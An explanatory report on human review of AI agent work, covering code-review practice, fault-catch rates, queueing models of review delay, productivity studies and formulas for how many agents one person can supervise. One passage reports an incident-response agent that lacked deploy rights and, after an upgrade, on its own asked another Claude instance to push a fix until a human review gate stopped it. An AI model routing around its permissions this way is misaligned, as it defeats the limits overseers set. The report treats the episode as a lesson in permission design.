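# Human review of AI agent outputs: throughput, bottlenecks and automated review

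## What it means for a person to review an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human input, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Its output is the finished work it submits for acceptance, such as a change to a program, a report or a drafted message. In human review, a person examines that output, or one of the agent's actions in producing it, and decides whether to accept it.

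Programmers reviewed each other's work long before agents existed. In 1976 Fagan formalised code inspection as a line-by-line reading in group meetings. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a 2013 study of Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird, describes the lighter practice that many companies adopted later, in which a colleague reads the change on screen when time allows and leaves comments. Agents now submit their work to the same process. Software teams log nearly every step of it, so most of the measurements in this report come from software, with some from medicine and computer security.

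### One code change, from task to production

Suppose a customer named O'Brien cannot check out of a web shop because the address form rejects apostrophes. A developer describes the problem to a coding agent. The agent searches the code, edits the rule for addresses, adds a test and opens a pull request (called a diff at Meta), which is a code change submitted for review before it joins the shared code.

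Automated checks come next. Most are deterministic checks, meaning tests, type checks or proof checks that give the same verdict every time without human or model judgement. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the scripts that run tests on changes made by Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, don't run by default until someone has looked at the change and pressed a button, because such scripts can have access to passwords and other secrets.

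A human reviewer then reads the change. Even if all the tests pass, the reviewer may ask whether the database behind the form can handle an apostrophe, since attackers use that character to inject commands. The agent revises the change in response to the comment. If the project requires approvals, approval from the developer who assigned the task to Copilot doesn't count, so someone else has to approve the change.

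That rule matters because the person who sets the task is often the only one who reviews the result. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests in public GitHub data. The comparable share for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's changes if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work.

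The approving reviewer no longer has to be human. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval of a pull request count, and to restrict this to certain files, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default. It allows a simple form of risk routing, in which each output is either accepted automatically or sent to a person, depending on its estimated risk.

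Once the change has its approvals, someone merges it into the shared code (Meta says "land"). It then goes to production, the live system that customers use. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta releases changes in stages while engineers watch the logs, ready to roll them back. A test or the first stage of a release may still reveal a fault that the reviewer missed.

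### A reply to a patient, and a security report

A drafted medical message has fewer safeguards. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum et al., 2025) reports on a 16-week study of 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital in 2024. Software sorted each patient's message into one of four categories, and the language model GPT-4 drafted a reply from the message and selected parts of the patient's record. The clinician saw the message and the draft side by side and could start from the draft or a blank page, but could not send the draft directly. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, though fewer than half of those replies kept more than a tenth of its wording. The hospital had tested its prompts beforehand, but there was no test suite to catch errors the clinician missed, and nobody can undo a message that a patient has read.

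An agent's security report is a claim that a program has a vulnerability in a particular place. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and publishes a count for each stage of the work on a public dashboard. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, reproducing each problem and judging its severity, and had confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to the maintainers of the affected software, including 3,225 that the outside firms had not reviewed. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629.

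Anthropic calls the firms' work triage. The word more often means a quick first sort of outputs into those to reject, fast-track or read in full, and the firms' work is much slower. The maintainer who receives the report then has to judge it again and write a fix. A false report that gets through takes up a volunteer's afternoon, though it doesn't damage the software.

### Three points at which a person can review

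A person can approve an action before it runs, as with GitHub's button for starting the test scripts. Approval at this point can prevent side effects, which later review cannot do. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that a coding tool without a tight sandbox, a sealed-off place to work in, can alter files, install software or run commands while it produces the change, before a reviewer sees the result. However, the agent has to wait for approval, and one task can involve a great many actions. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that approval slows down feedback on the agent's work, and describes a setting that lets administrators remove the requirement.

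Hard limits on what an agent can do make some of these approvals unnecessary, but only if someone has thought of every way around the limits. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes an agent there that investigates incidents. It could read logs and post messages but could not deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it decided on its own to ask another Claude instance, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the attempt. Clinton concludes that an agent's permissions should be counted as including its access to other agents.

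A person can also approve the finished output before its release, as the code reviewer and the clinician do. This can stop any fault that is visible in the result, but someone must read each output carefully, so review time grows with the number of outputs and their length. At the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept at least a tenth of the GPT-4 draft took a median of 53 seconds before they began their reply, against 34 seconds for those who started from a blank page. They then wrote faster, in 74 seconds against 88, and the total times of 153 and 157 seconds did not differ significantly. Clinicians would still have to read drafts from a better model, though they might need to edit them less.

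Meta uses a form of review that takes less human effort for some agent-written changes. After automated approval, the change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. If nobody does, the change goes ahead, so this review can stop only changes that someone happens to open.

The remaining option is to inspect a sample afterwards. Clinton writes that where Claude reviews and merges code at Anthropic, the company logs every approval with the reasons for it, and people check a sample weighted towards risky changes. These checks come too late to stop a bad change from going through, but they let a team undo it, look for others like it and find out whether the automatic approvals deserve trust. The team also controls the workload by choosing the sample size, which is a great advantage when volume keeps rising.

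However, small samples often miss rare faults. If 10 of 1,000 outputs share a fault and inspectors check a random 5%, the chance that they see none of the ten is about 60% (0.95^10). Sampling riskier outputs more heavily improves those odds only if the risk estimates are reasonably accurate. Inspection afterwards is well suited to reversible work, such as most code changes, but poorly suited to a message about a drug dose.

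Deferred review is different from sampling. Meta allows it for some low-risk changes by human authors: the author lands the change at once and a colleague reads it later. If the colleague reads every change, deferred review removes the wait but takes just as much of the colleague's attention.

### What review is for

Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers, and 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But when they sorted 570 review comments by subject, only 78 (14%) concerned defects, and most of those were small logic errors. More than twice as many comments asked for tidier or more readable code. They think this is probably because finding a deep fault requires understanding the change, and reviewers often didn't understand it. Consistent with this, 91% of the programmers said unfamiliar files took them longer to review.

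Review also spreads knowledge of the work. All but one of the 17 developers and testers whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed mentioned learning without being asked about it. A reviewer learns that the address rule has changed and where to find it in the code, and can fix it when the author is on holiday. This purpose arguably matters more when an agent is the author, because the reviewer may be the only person who reads the code.

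Review also makes a named person answerable for the work. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) reports, from engineers' own accounts, that a team shares responsibility for quality when colleagues review each other, but that responsibility falls back on the individual engineer and their own standards when a language model does the reviewing. In medicine, review can also have legal consequences. California's Assembly Bill 3030, which the legislation tracker AGORA lists as enacted, requires clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), the requirement doesn't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message, so the exemption depends on who read it and not on what they noticed.

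Something that replaces the reviewer can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. A test for apostrophes will catch the O'Brien fault whenever it recurs, but colleagues learn nothing when the test passes, and nobody can hold it accountable. A manager who approves changes without reading them is accountable for them but won't find any faults.

Review by a model is the contested case. The model may check work produced by itself or another copy of itself (self-review) or by a different model (cross-model review). Both kinds of review can find real faults. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a retrospective test suggesting that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service.

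Monperrus (2026) goes further in *The End of Code Review* and argues that agents can now serve every goal of review at lower cost, including spreading knowledge, because they can write explanations and summaries for every change. Agarwal and colleagues analysed blog posts and forum threads by practitioners, who tend to disagree that agents can replace human review in spreading knowledge. One wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it."

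Neither side has measured the loss. Monperrus argues from existing studies, and Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as claims for others to test. Still, the practitioners seem to have the stronger argument about knowledge. A summary informs a team only if people read it, and the substitution was supposed to save the time they would spend reading. Monperrus also grants that informal conversation between colleagues would suffer, and keeps human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports a similar preference among developers, who want AI to flag problems but not to take final accountability.

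The finding that only 14% of comments concern defects weakens the case for human review as a way to catch them. It also means that much of what human review provides is something other than catching defects, and a better defect-finder would not replace that.

### Counting caught and missed faults

Finding faults is the purpose of review that researchers can most easily measure. In a hypothetical batch of 100 outputs, 20 are faulty, and a reviewer stops 22 of the 100.

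| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty output | 14 (caught) | 6 (escaped errors) | 20 |
| Sound output | 8 (false alarms) | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer stops. In this example, the reviewer stops 14 of 20, or 70%. A false alarm is a sound output that the reviewer marks as faulty. The reviewer does this to 8 of the 80 sound outputs, a rate of 10%. An escaped error is a fault that passes review and takes effect. Six of the 78 accepted outputs, or one in 13, contain one.

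When the agent improves, fewer errors escape the same reviewer, but a larger share of the reviewer's flags are mistaken. If only 2 outputs in 100 are faulty, a reviewer who catches 70% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 10% of good ones will, on average, catch 1.4 faults and raise 9.8 false alarms, so seven in eight flags are mistaken.

Published percentages can describe different cells of this table. The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines that figure as the share that proved real, including duplicates and bugs that nobody intends to fix. It measures the quality of the agent's outputs, not how many false claims the firms let through. A catch rate is harder to measure because it requires knowing about the faults that everyone missed. Researchers therefore often plant faults on purpose, called seeded errors, and measure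 how often reviewers notice them.

### How much there is to review

Clinton wrote in August 2026 that Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges, and that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Both figures count lines of code. Other accounts use different baselines for the increase. The body of *When AI builds itself* compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, while Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, gives 2021 to 2024. These two baselines differ little because output per engineer stayed flat until 2025.

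Producing more code doesn't necessarily mean accomplishing more. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa infers from it that researchers' total output at least doubled, but some colleagues at METR reject the assumptions behind that inference. The raw line count is less misleading as a measure of review work, because reviewers have to read the unnecessary lines too.

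Meta's figures support the same conclusion. Over one year, the number of lines in each change that a person landed rose by 105.9% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, which together would mean roughly three times as much code per developer. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in changes per developer to agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same year because review capacity, the number of outputs that the available reviewers can properly check in a given time, had not kept up. Anthropic also describes human code review as a new bottleneck.

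## Why review time limits how much agents can deliver

Reviewers can fall badly behind even when they have enough hours in the week to check everything, because outputs arrive unevenly and some take much longer to check than others. Work piles up on busy days, and a reviewer with little spare time may need weeks to clear the backlog.

### How a modest rise in volume causes a long delay

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, offers a simple formula for a single reviewer:

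W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Here W is the average time in days from an output's arrival to the end of its review, and capacity and arrivals are both measured in outputs per day.

Suppose a reviewer can check 10 code changes a day and 6 arrive. The average change takes 1/(10 − 6) = 0.25 days to get through review, of which 0.1 days is the review itself and the rest is waiting. If the developers adopt agents and submit 35.7% more changes, 8.14 arrive each day and the average time more than doubles, to 1/(10 − 8.14) = 0.54 days.

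The new changes may also be longer or harder to follow. If each review takes 20% longer, capacity drops to 8.33 changes a day. That leaves a margin of only 0.19 changes a day, and the average time rises to 5.2 days.

| | Arrivals per day | Capacity per day | Utilisation | Average time | Changes waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 6 | 10 | 60% | 0.25 days | 1.5 |
| 35.7% more changes | 8.14 | 10 | 81% | 0.54 days | 4.4 |
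| Each review also takes 20% longer | 8.14 | 8.33 | 98% | 5.2 days | 43 |

Utilisation is arrivals divided by capacity. The last column is arrivals multiplied by average time.

If reviews took 23% longer instead of 20%, arrivals would exceed the reviewer's capacity and the queue would keep growing. The team would then deliver only what the reviewer could check, so faster agents would lengthen the queue without getting more work to customers.

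The formula assumes that changes arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. Finally, it assumes that a single reviewer takes one change at a time without picking out the quick ones, that nobody withdraws a change, and that the queue has had time to settle.

None of these assumptions holds for real teams. If every review took the same time, the waiting would halve and the 5.2 days would become 2.7. If a developer starts several agents that finish together, changes arrive in bursts and the waits get longer. At 98% utilisation, a queue takes more than a year to get close to its long-run average, and most teams would change something before then.

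Revisions add to the load too. If reviewers return a change to its author in a quarter of reviews and review it again after revision, 6 new changes a day lead to 8 reviews a day (6/0.75).

### What happened when companies adopted agents

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) measured the effects at real companies, using records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records cover coding activity on GitHub, calendars, and tasks in Jira, a program teams use to list work to be done.

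Because companies adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes in work at companies that had adopted them with changes over the same months at companies that hadn't yet done so, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. This isolates the effect of AI only if both groups would have changed in the same way without it. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption by very different amounts, for reasons that have little to do with a company's growth. That is plausible, but a company that gets through those steps quickly may also be quick to change other things.

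The results have shifted as more data came in. In the August 2026 version, which used data up to March, agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. Finished tasks didn't rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%. The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 companies, as Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode about the paper, also notes. Its data run to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives these estimates from it:

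| Measure | Change after a company adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review time | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

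A Jira issue is one task, which counts as resolved once the code is in production. The number of resolved issues rose by well under half as much as the number of pull requests.

Longer queues alone can't explain that gap. As long as pull requests arrive more slowly than reviewers can handle them, queues delay work but all of it eventually gets through, so 35.7% more pull requests would in time mean 35.7% more finished ones. Output must have lagged because developers abandoned some of the extra pull requests, needed more of them for each task, or still had some waiting when the data ended.

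Chen and Stratton attribute the shortfall to review. In their August version, they report that a larger share of changes needed revision after companies adopted agents, and revisions use up review time without finishing more tasks. They also checked whether tasks had become bigger by predicting how long an engineer would need for each one, and found no sign of growth.

Other causes may have contributed to the shortfall. Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary version of the paper, points to slow decisions about requirements and design, and to companies that use AI mainly for low-risk work such as fixing old bugs. The longer waits show that review got slower, but not how much of the shortfall came from review.

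Other data show a similar gap between activity and delivery. Larridin, a software vendor, cites a 2026 report by CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for software teams. The median team's throughput rose 15% in a year on feature branches, where developers work on changes separately, but fell 7% on the main branch, which holds the shared code. Larridin accepts that such figures don't prove review is the bottleneck in every organisation.

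### Why the delay grew less than the formula suggests

In the example, 35.7% more changes raised the average time by 115%, even with no slowdown in reviewing. At the companies in the November data, the time to approval rose by only 56.1%, even though active review also took 58.5% longer. If each change had taken the reviewer in the example 58.5% more effort, capacity would have fallen to 6.3 changes a day, below the 8.14 arriving, and the queue would have grown without limit.

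The most direct reason is that companies moved people from coding to review. With 43.4% more review time, the reviewer in the example could check 14.3 changes of the original kind per day. If each change then took 34% more effort, the reviewer could check about 10.7 a day, and the average time would be 0.39 days, 56% above the original 0.25.

That is only one combination that fits. If a reviewer started with 5 changes a day instead of 6, the extra volume would also raise the average time by 56%, from 0.20 to 0.31 days, with no extra reviewing time and no harder changes. The delay depends so heavily on how busy reviewers were at the start that we can't tell from the average which explanation is right.

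Active review time probably also overstates the reviewer's effort. If it counts the hours between the first look and the approval, it includes pauses while the author makes revisions or the reviewer attends a meeting. Developers may also hold back changes when they see that reviewers are swamped, which keeps the queue shorter than the formula implies. Some reviewers may also read less carefully, which keeps delays short but makes the check weaker.

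Reviewers also don't take changes in order of arrival. Larridin quotes figures from LinearB, another vendor, which analysed 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. Agents' pull requests waited 1,055 minutes for a reviewer, compared with 201 minutes for unassisted ones. AI-assisted pull requests were also longer (408 lines at the 75th percentile, compared with 157 for unassisted ones), which may be partly why reviewers put such work off. A company's average delay can therefore look tolerable even when agents' pull requests wait most of a day.

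### Whether more faults got through

The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly after companies adopted agents. Since each developer was producing more code, this suggests fewer reported bugs per change, or at least not many more. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams faced with much more code approve it without reading it properly, and that their software breaks more often as a result. He withdrew both claims after reading the November version, because reviewers at these companies spent more time on changes and left more comments.

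But the measure has serious gaps. A bug report exists only if someone notices a fault and files it, and some faults take months to appear. Woodruff points out that counting Jira bug reports is very different from counting outages, and that the paper has no data on incidents. One of the 21 engineers whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve such code. Woodruff also suspects that companies that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

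Woodruff attributes the gap between pull requests and delivered software to faults that reviewers caught and sent back. The increase in comments and revisions is consistent with this explanation, but nobody counted the faults, and at Microsoft only a small minority of review comments concerned defects. Some of the extra review rounds probably dealt with style, misunderstandings, or explanations of what the agent had done.

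### What faster review would be worth

Chen and Stratton also simulate the years to 2031. If review stays at its current speed, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off, according to Woodruff. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Over five years, these increases average about 10% and 35% a year, respectively.

These numbers depend on the economists' model and on how coding speed develops, so they are most useful for comparing the two cases. The first case levels off because extra code eventually adds almost nothing when the same people must check it. That result is fairly robust, but the 341.4% is much less certain because it assumes that nothing else, such as deciding what to build, becomes the next bottleneck.

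The comparison gives managers a strong reason to speed up review, and Woodruff contrasts two ways to do this. Managers can introduce smaller changes, better tests and tools that help a person understand a change, or they can simply raise the limit for automatic approval. Approval times fall in both cases, so the two look identical on a dashboard. Targets can add to the temptation to check less, because a team can meet some targets that way. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set such a target in June 2025, aiming to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

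Woodruff wants companies to protect the human review bottleneck because it keeps poor code away from customers. Monperrus sees the bottleneck as a reason to stop requiring human review, and calls mandatory human review of agent-written code a dead end because it neither scales nor gives meaningful assurance. The November data support Monperrus on scale. They slightly support Woodruff on assurance, because bug reports stayed level while volume rose, but they can't separate the effect of human reviewers from that of tests and automated reviewers.

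### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) follow individual developers from the lines they write to the software they release. Their data cover more than 100,000 people on GitHub and three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that a developer watches and corrects as they work; and autonomous agents that take a task and return a finished pull request.

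Demirer and colleagues ran a matched event study, which aligns people by the date they first used a tool and tracks what changed afterwards. They paired each adopter with a developer of similar recent activity who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Many developers in the same year would have been using AI privately, so comparing adopters with them would have understated the effect. The researchers measured activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the initial experimentation had passed.

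| Tool | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +51% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Agents alongside a developer | +741% | +187% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +52% | +34% | +72% | +14% | Not estimated |

A commit is a saved batch of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users. The effect generally shrinks from left to right. The main exception is that autonomous agents increase pull requests more than commits, presumably because they open pull requests themselves.

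People often start using a new tool when they are about to be busy, which would inflate the tool's measured effect. To test this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, had an effect of about 23%. Even if all of the Docker effect is bias, most of the 109% effect for agents remains.

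The averages give every developer equal weight, including those who code only occasionally. With agents working alongside them, the least active quarter of developers raised their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. A professional team should probably expect an increase closer to 62%.

Across all three generations combined, the paper's headline result is 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. This contrast is slightly unfair because the commit figure includes autonomous agents and the release figure doesn't. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that such agents can't release software directly, so the researchers estimated no effect on releases for them. Without autonomous agents, the comparison is about 140% against 30%, which is still a large drop.

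### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further effort, such as reviewing, integrating or deciding what to include. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one of these two inputs can replace the other. At zero, neither can replace the other, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without extra wheels. The higher the elasticity, the more extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, which is close to the bicycle case.

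If the supply of code grows by a factor A while human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor of

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ is the elasticity and θ is the weight of code in the stage's output. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. Suppose code and human effort have equal weights, so θ = 0.5. Doubling the code then gives (0.5 × 2^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.21, so output rises by 21%. With unlimited code, the first term disappears and the result is 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26. Even an infinitely productive agent would raise output by only 26%.

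For comparison, at an elasticity of 1, doubling the code would raise output by 41%, and there would be no ceiling.

Extra human effort becomes much more valuable once code is plentiful. After code has doubled, doubling human effort too raises output from 1.21 to 2 times its original level, a 65% gain. Making code unlimited instead would add only 4%. The gain from extra code also shrinks at each stage, so the 21% gain falls to about 9% after a second stage of the same kind.

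The model sets an even stricter limit when an agent does part of a stage. Useful output is then the smaller of what the agent produces and what the person has time to review. A developer who has five hours and can review four outputs an hour can review only 20, so a 21st adds nothing. Raising the limit requires more review hours or outputs that take less time to check. The limit assumes that a person reviews every output, which isn't true of teams that accept some without human review. The model treats full automation as a separate case with no such limit.

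The formula holds human effort fixed. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that in practice developers would shift their time to where it is scarce, and Chen and Stratton found that companies did this by moving labour into review. A company that can reorganise should therefore gain more than the 21% in the example.

### How much of the drop is due to review

Demirer and colleagues find that the effect of agents working alongside a developer falls from 741% for lines of code to 65% for pull requests and 20% for releases. They don't measure review times, and only the drop from pull requests to releases can involve a coworker's review. Before that, developers check and discard some of what their own agents write, which is also review, but agents may also write longer code for the same result.

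Besides review, the later stages include testing the product, deciding when it is ready and working out what users want. One release can also contain more improvements than the last, so a count of releases can miss part of the gain. Quartz (2026) adds that part of the gap may be a delay, since code may ship weeks or months after someone writes it. It also notes that the study leaves out companies' internal software. The data on agents cover adoption in 2025, so they miss later improvements in models.

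Lack of demand can also limit what agents deliver, and faster review would not fix that. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

Demirer and colleagues give good evidence that human work later in the process limits the gains from agents, but their evidence can't show how much of that work is review. Chen and Stratton observe review directly inside companies and find that it became slower and took up more labour. Demirer told Eastwood that the bottlenecks reflect ways of working designed before AI, and suggested moving people towards merging, releasing and maintaining software.

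### Why review capacity is hard to buy

Hiring more reviewers doesn't immediately fix a shortage, because most reviews need someone who already knows the code, and even experienced new employees have to learn it first. In the November data, someone familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, compared with the 17.2% expected if companies had chosen reviewers at random. One reason is that unfamiliar files take longer to review, according to the programmers at Microsoft.

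This also stops colleagues from sharing the load. Suppose two reviewers can each check 10 changes a day, and 8.14 changes arrive per reviewer each day. If each knows only their own half of the code, a change takes an average of 0.54 days to get through review. If both can review everything and share one queue, the average falls to 0.30 days, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. A company could nearly halve its review delay without hiring anyone if its reviewers learned each other's code, but that also takes time, and agents make it harder by changing the code faster.

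Often, very few people have the knowledge needed to review the work. *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, a developer's blog post, describes how AI brings "more PRs, same two people signing off". The developer runs seven Claude sessions in parallel, each producing a pull request with tests, but can deliver only as much as one person can review before switching between tasks becomes too much. The developer also reports that working this way makes each judgement shallower. If this is common, adding agents lowers review quality as well as lengthening the queue.

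Existing staff can work longer hours, but only for a while. Scientific American describes a report by Multitudes, a New Zealand company that tracks software teams, on more than 500 developers. Engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests, but also submitted 19.6% more code outside their normal hours. The figures suggest that some of the rise in output came from longer days, though they don't show how much of the extra time went on review.

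Companies can also hire for reviewing ability. One practitioner quoted in *Coding With AI* (2025) called code review "by far the most important skill" and said companies should probably have been testing for it in interviews. Better interviews help a company find good reviewers but don't increase the total number of them.

### Where future reviewers will come from

Developers have traditionally learned to judge code by writing it, usually in junior jobs, which are becoming scarcer. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed American payroll records up to September 2025. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers, while that of experienced workers remained stable. The falls were mostly in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it.

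Agents appear to have a similar effect on hiring. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, combined 34.8 million US job advertisements with data on companies' and individuals' use of AI agents. He measured a company's exposure by how closely its share price moved with total agent use. In the six months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 4.73% lower growth in job advertisements. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs and was not significant for senior ones. Share prices measure exposure only indirectly because they reflect investors' expectations, but Tsyvinski found that the measure agreed with what companies told investors about their use of AI.

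In their August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on companies' total employment and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers alone was less precise and ruled out only a fall of more than 13.8%. These results are compatible with a drop in junior hiring, because such a drop reduces the total workforce slowly. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, likewise describes few layoffs but less hiring.

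Review capacity would suffer only later, when experienced staff leave and fewer people have learned the code well enough to replace them. The beginners who do find jobs may also learn less about how to review if agents write most of their code. But they will review far more code than earlier beginners did, and they can ask an agent to explain it. Review capacity will depend on the number of junior jobs and, just as much, on whether reviewing code with an agent's help teaches judgement as well as writing it does.

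Companies may need fewer reviewers by the time their experienced ones leave. Yamashita (2026), on the Japanese news site ITmedia, reports that Chen and Stratton estimate engineering jobs could fall by up to 76% by 2031, and that the key factor is AI's ability to review code. A company that stops training beginners is relying on AI to get better at reviewing code before its experienced reviewers leave.

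## How many agents one person can supervise, and when delegation saves time

A person can supervise several agents at once because each agent works alone for a while before it needs attention. How many depends on how long an agent can run unattended and how much of the person's time it needs when it stops. Whether delegation saves time also depends on how often the agent succeeds, because the person has to review each failed attempt and then do the task without the agent.

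### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study robots worked on this problem long before coding agents existed. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once:

fan-out = unattended time / interaction time + 1

Unattended time, also called neglect time, is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns away. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again. For an AI agent, interaction time includes reading the output, deciding what to do about it and writing the next instruction.

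If an agent runs for 30 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of attention, one person can supervise 30/6 + 1 = 6 agents. While one agent runs, the person has just enough time to deal with the other five. If each agent needs 15 minutes of attention, the number falls to three.

These numbers are upper limits. Someone supervising six such agents has no time for other work. Supervising four would take two thirds of the day.

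Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan as an instruction. Choosing and understanding take longer when there are more robots, but planning time changes little. They think the effort of understanding each robot's situation is probably what limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. A developer who returns to an agent after dealing with five others has to remember what the task was and what the agent had tried. If that adds 3 minutes to each 6-minute interaction, the limit falls from six agents to about four.

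Software can choose which agent the person sees next, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that this can backfire. A system that flags robots making no progress may keep sending the operator back to one with a broken wheel, even though it would be best to abandon it. The operator may also take longer to understand the situation if it isn't clear why the system chose that robot.

The formula works best when the tasks are separate. Crandall and Cummings (2007), for example, restricted their study of robot teams to similar robots with independent tasks. Coding agents often change the same code, so one agent's change can force the developer to return to another agent's work.

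### When agents have to wait for attention

The basic formula assumes that agents stop at convenient times. In practice, several may stop together, and all but one must wait. Cummings and colleagues later corrected for this by adding the average waiting time:

fan-out = unattended time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of 4 minutes, the limit in the example falls from six agents to four (30/10 + 1).

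This correction comes from research on drones, which keep burning fuel while they wait for instructions. A coding agent costs almost nothing while it waits, so a developer may sensibly run more agents than the corrected formula allows. But the benefit shrinks quickly, because the developer can complete at most 10 interactions an hour, however many agents are running. Suppose the 30 and 6 minutes are averages and the actual times are exponentially distributed. With six agents, the developer completes about 8.1 interactions an hour and each agent waits 8.5 minutes on average. With ten agents, the developer completes 9.8 an hour, but the average wait is 25 minutes.

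### Why longer runs may not raise the number

Agents can now work alone for much longer than they could a year ago, but this doesn't necessarily let one person supervise more of them, because a longer run usually produces more work to check. If each run grows from 30 minutes to two hours and the attention it needs grows from 6 minutes to 24, one person can still supervise only six agents.

Some of the attention is a fixed cost, such as the time it takes to describe the task. Suppose the description takes 3 minutes and the person then needs 1 minute of review for every 10 minutes of the run:

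| Unattended run | Attention needed | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 |
| 2 hours | 15 minutes | 9 |
| 8 hours | 51 minutes | 10.4 |
| Unlimited | One tenth of the run | 11 |

Longer runs at first let one person supervise more agents, because they spread the fixed time per run over more work, but the number never exceeds 11. If the person could review each 10 minutes of work in 30 seconds, the limit would be 21. Once runs are long enough, making the work quicker to check therefore helps more than making the runs longer.

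Olsen and Goodrich give other reasons not to pursue long unattended times for their own sake. An operator can ignore a robot for longer if it is slowed down, but the robot usually gets less done. A robot that takes its instructions in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take more effort than the robot saves.

People also step in before a robot stops. In Olsen and Goodrich's experiments, users often noticed a problem before the robot did, for example when it was heading quickly towards its target along a dead end. Users who trusted a robot less stepped in sooner. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood later based the formula on activity time, which ends when the robot stops or the person gives it a new instruction. By that measure, an agent that can run for eight hours has an activity time of one hour if its user checks on it every hour.

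### How many agents people actually run

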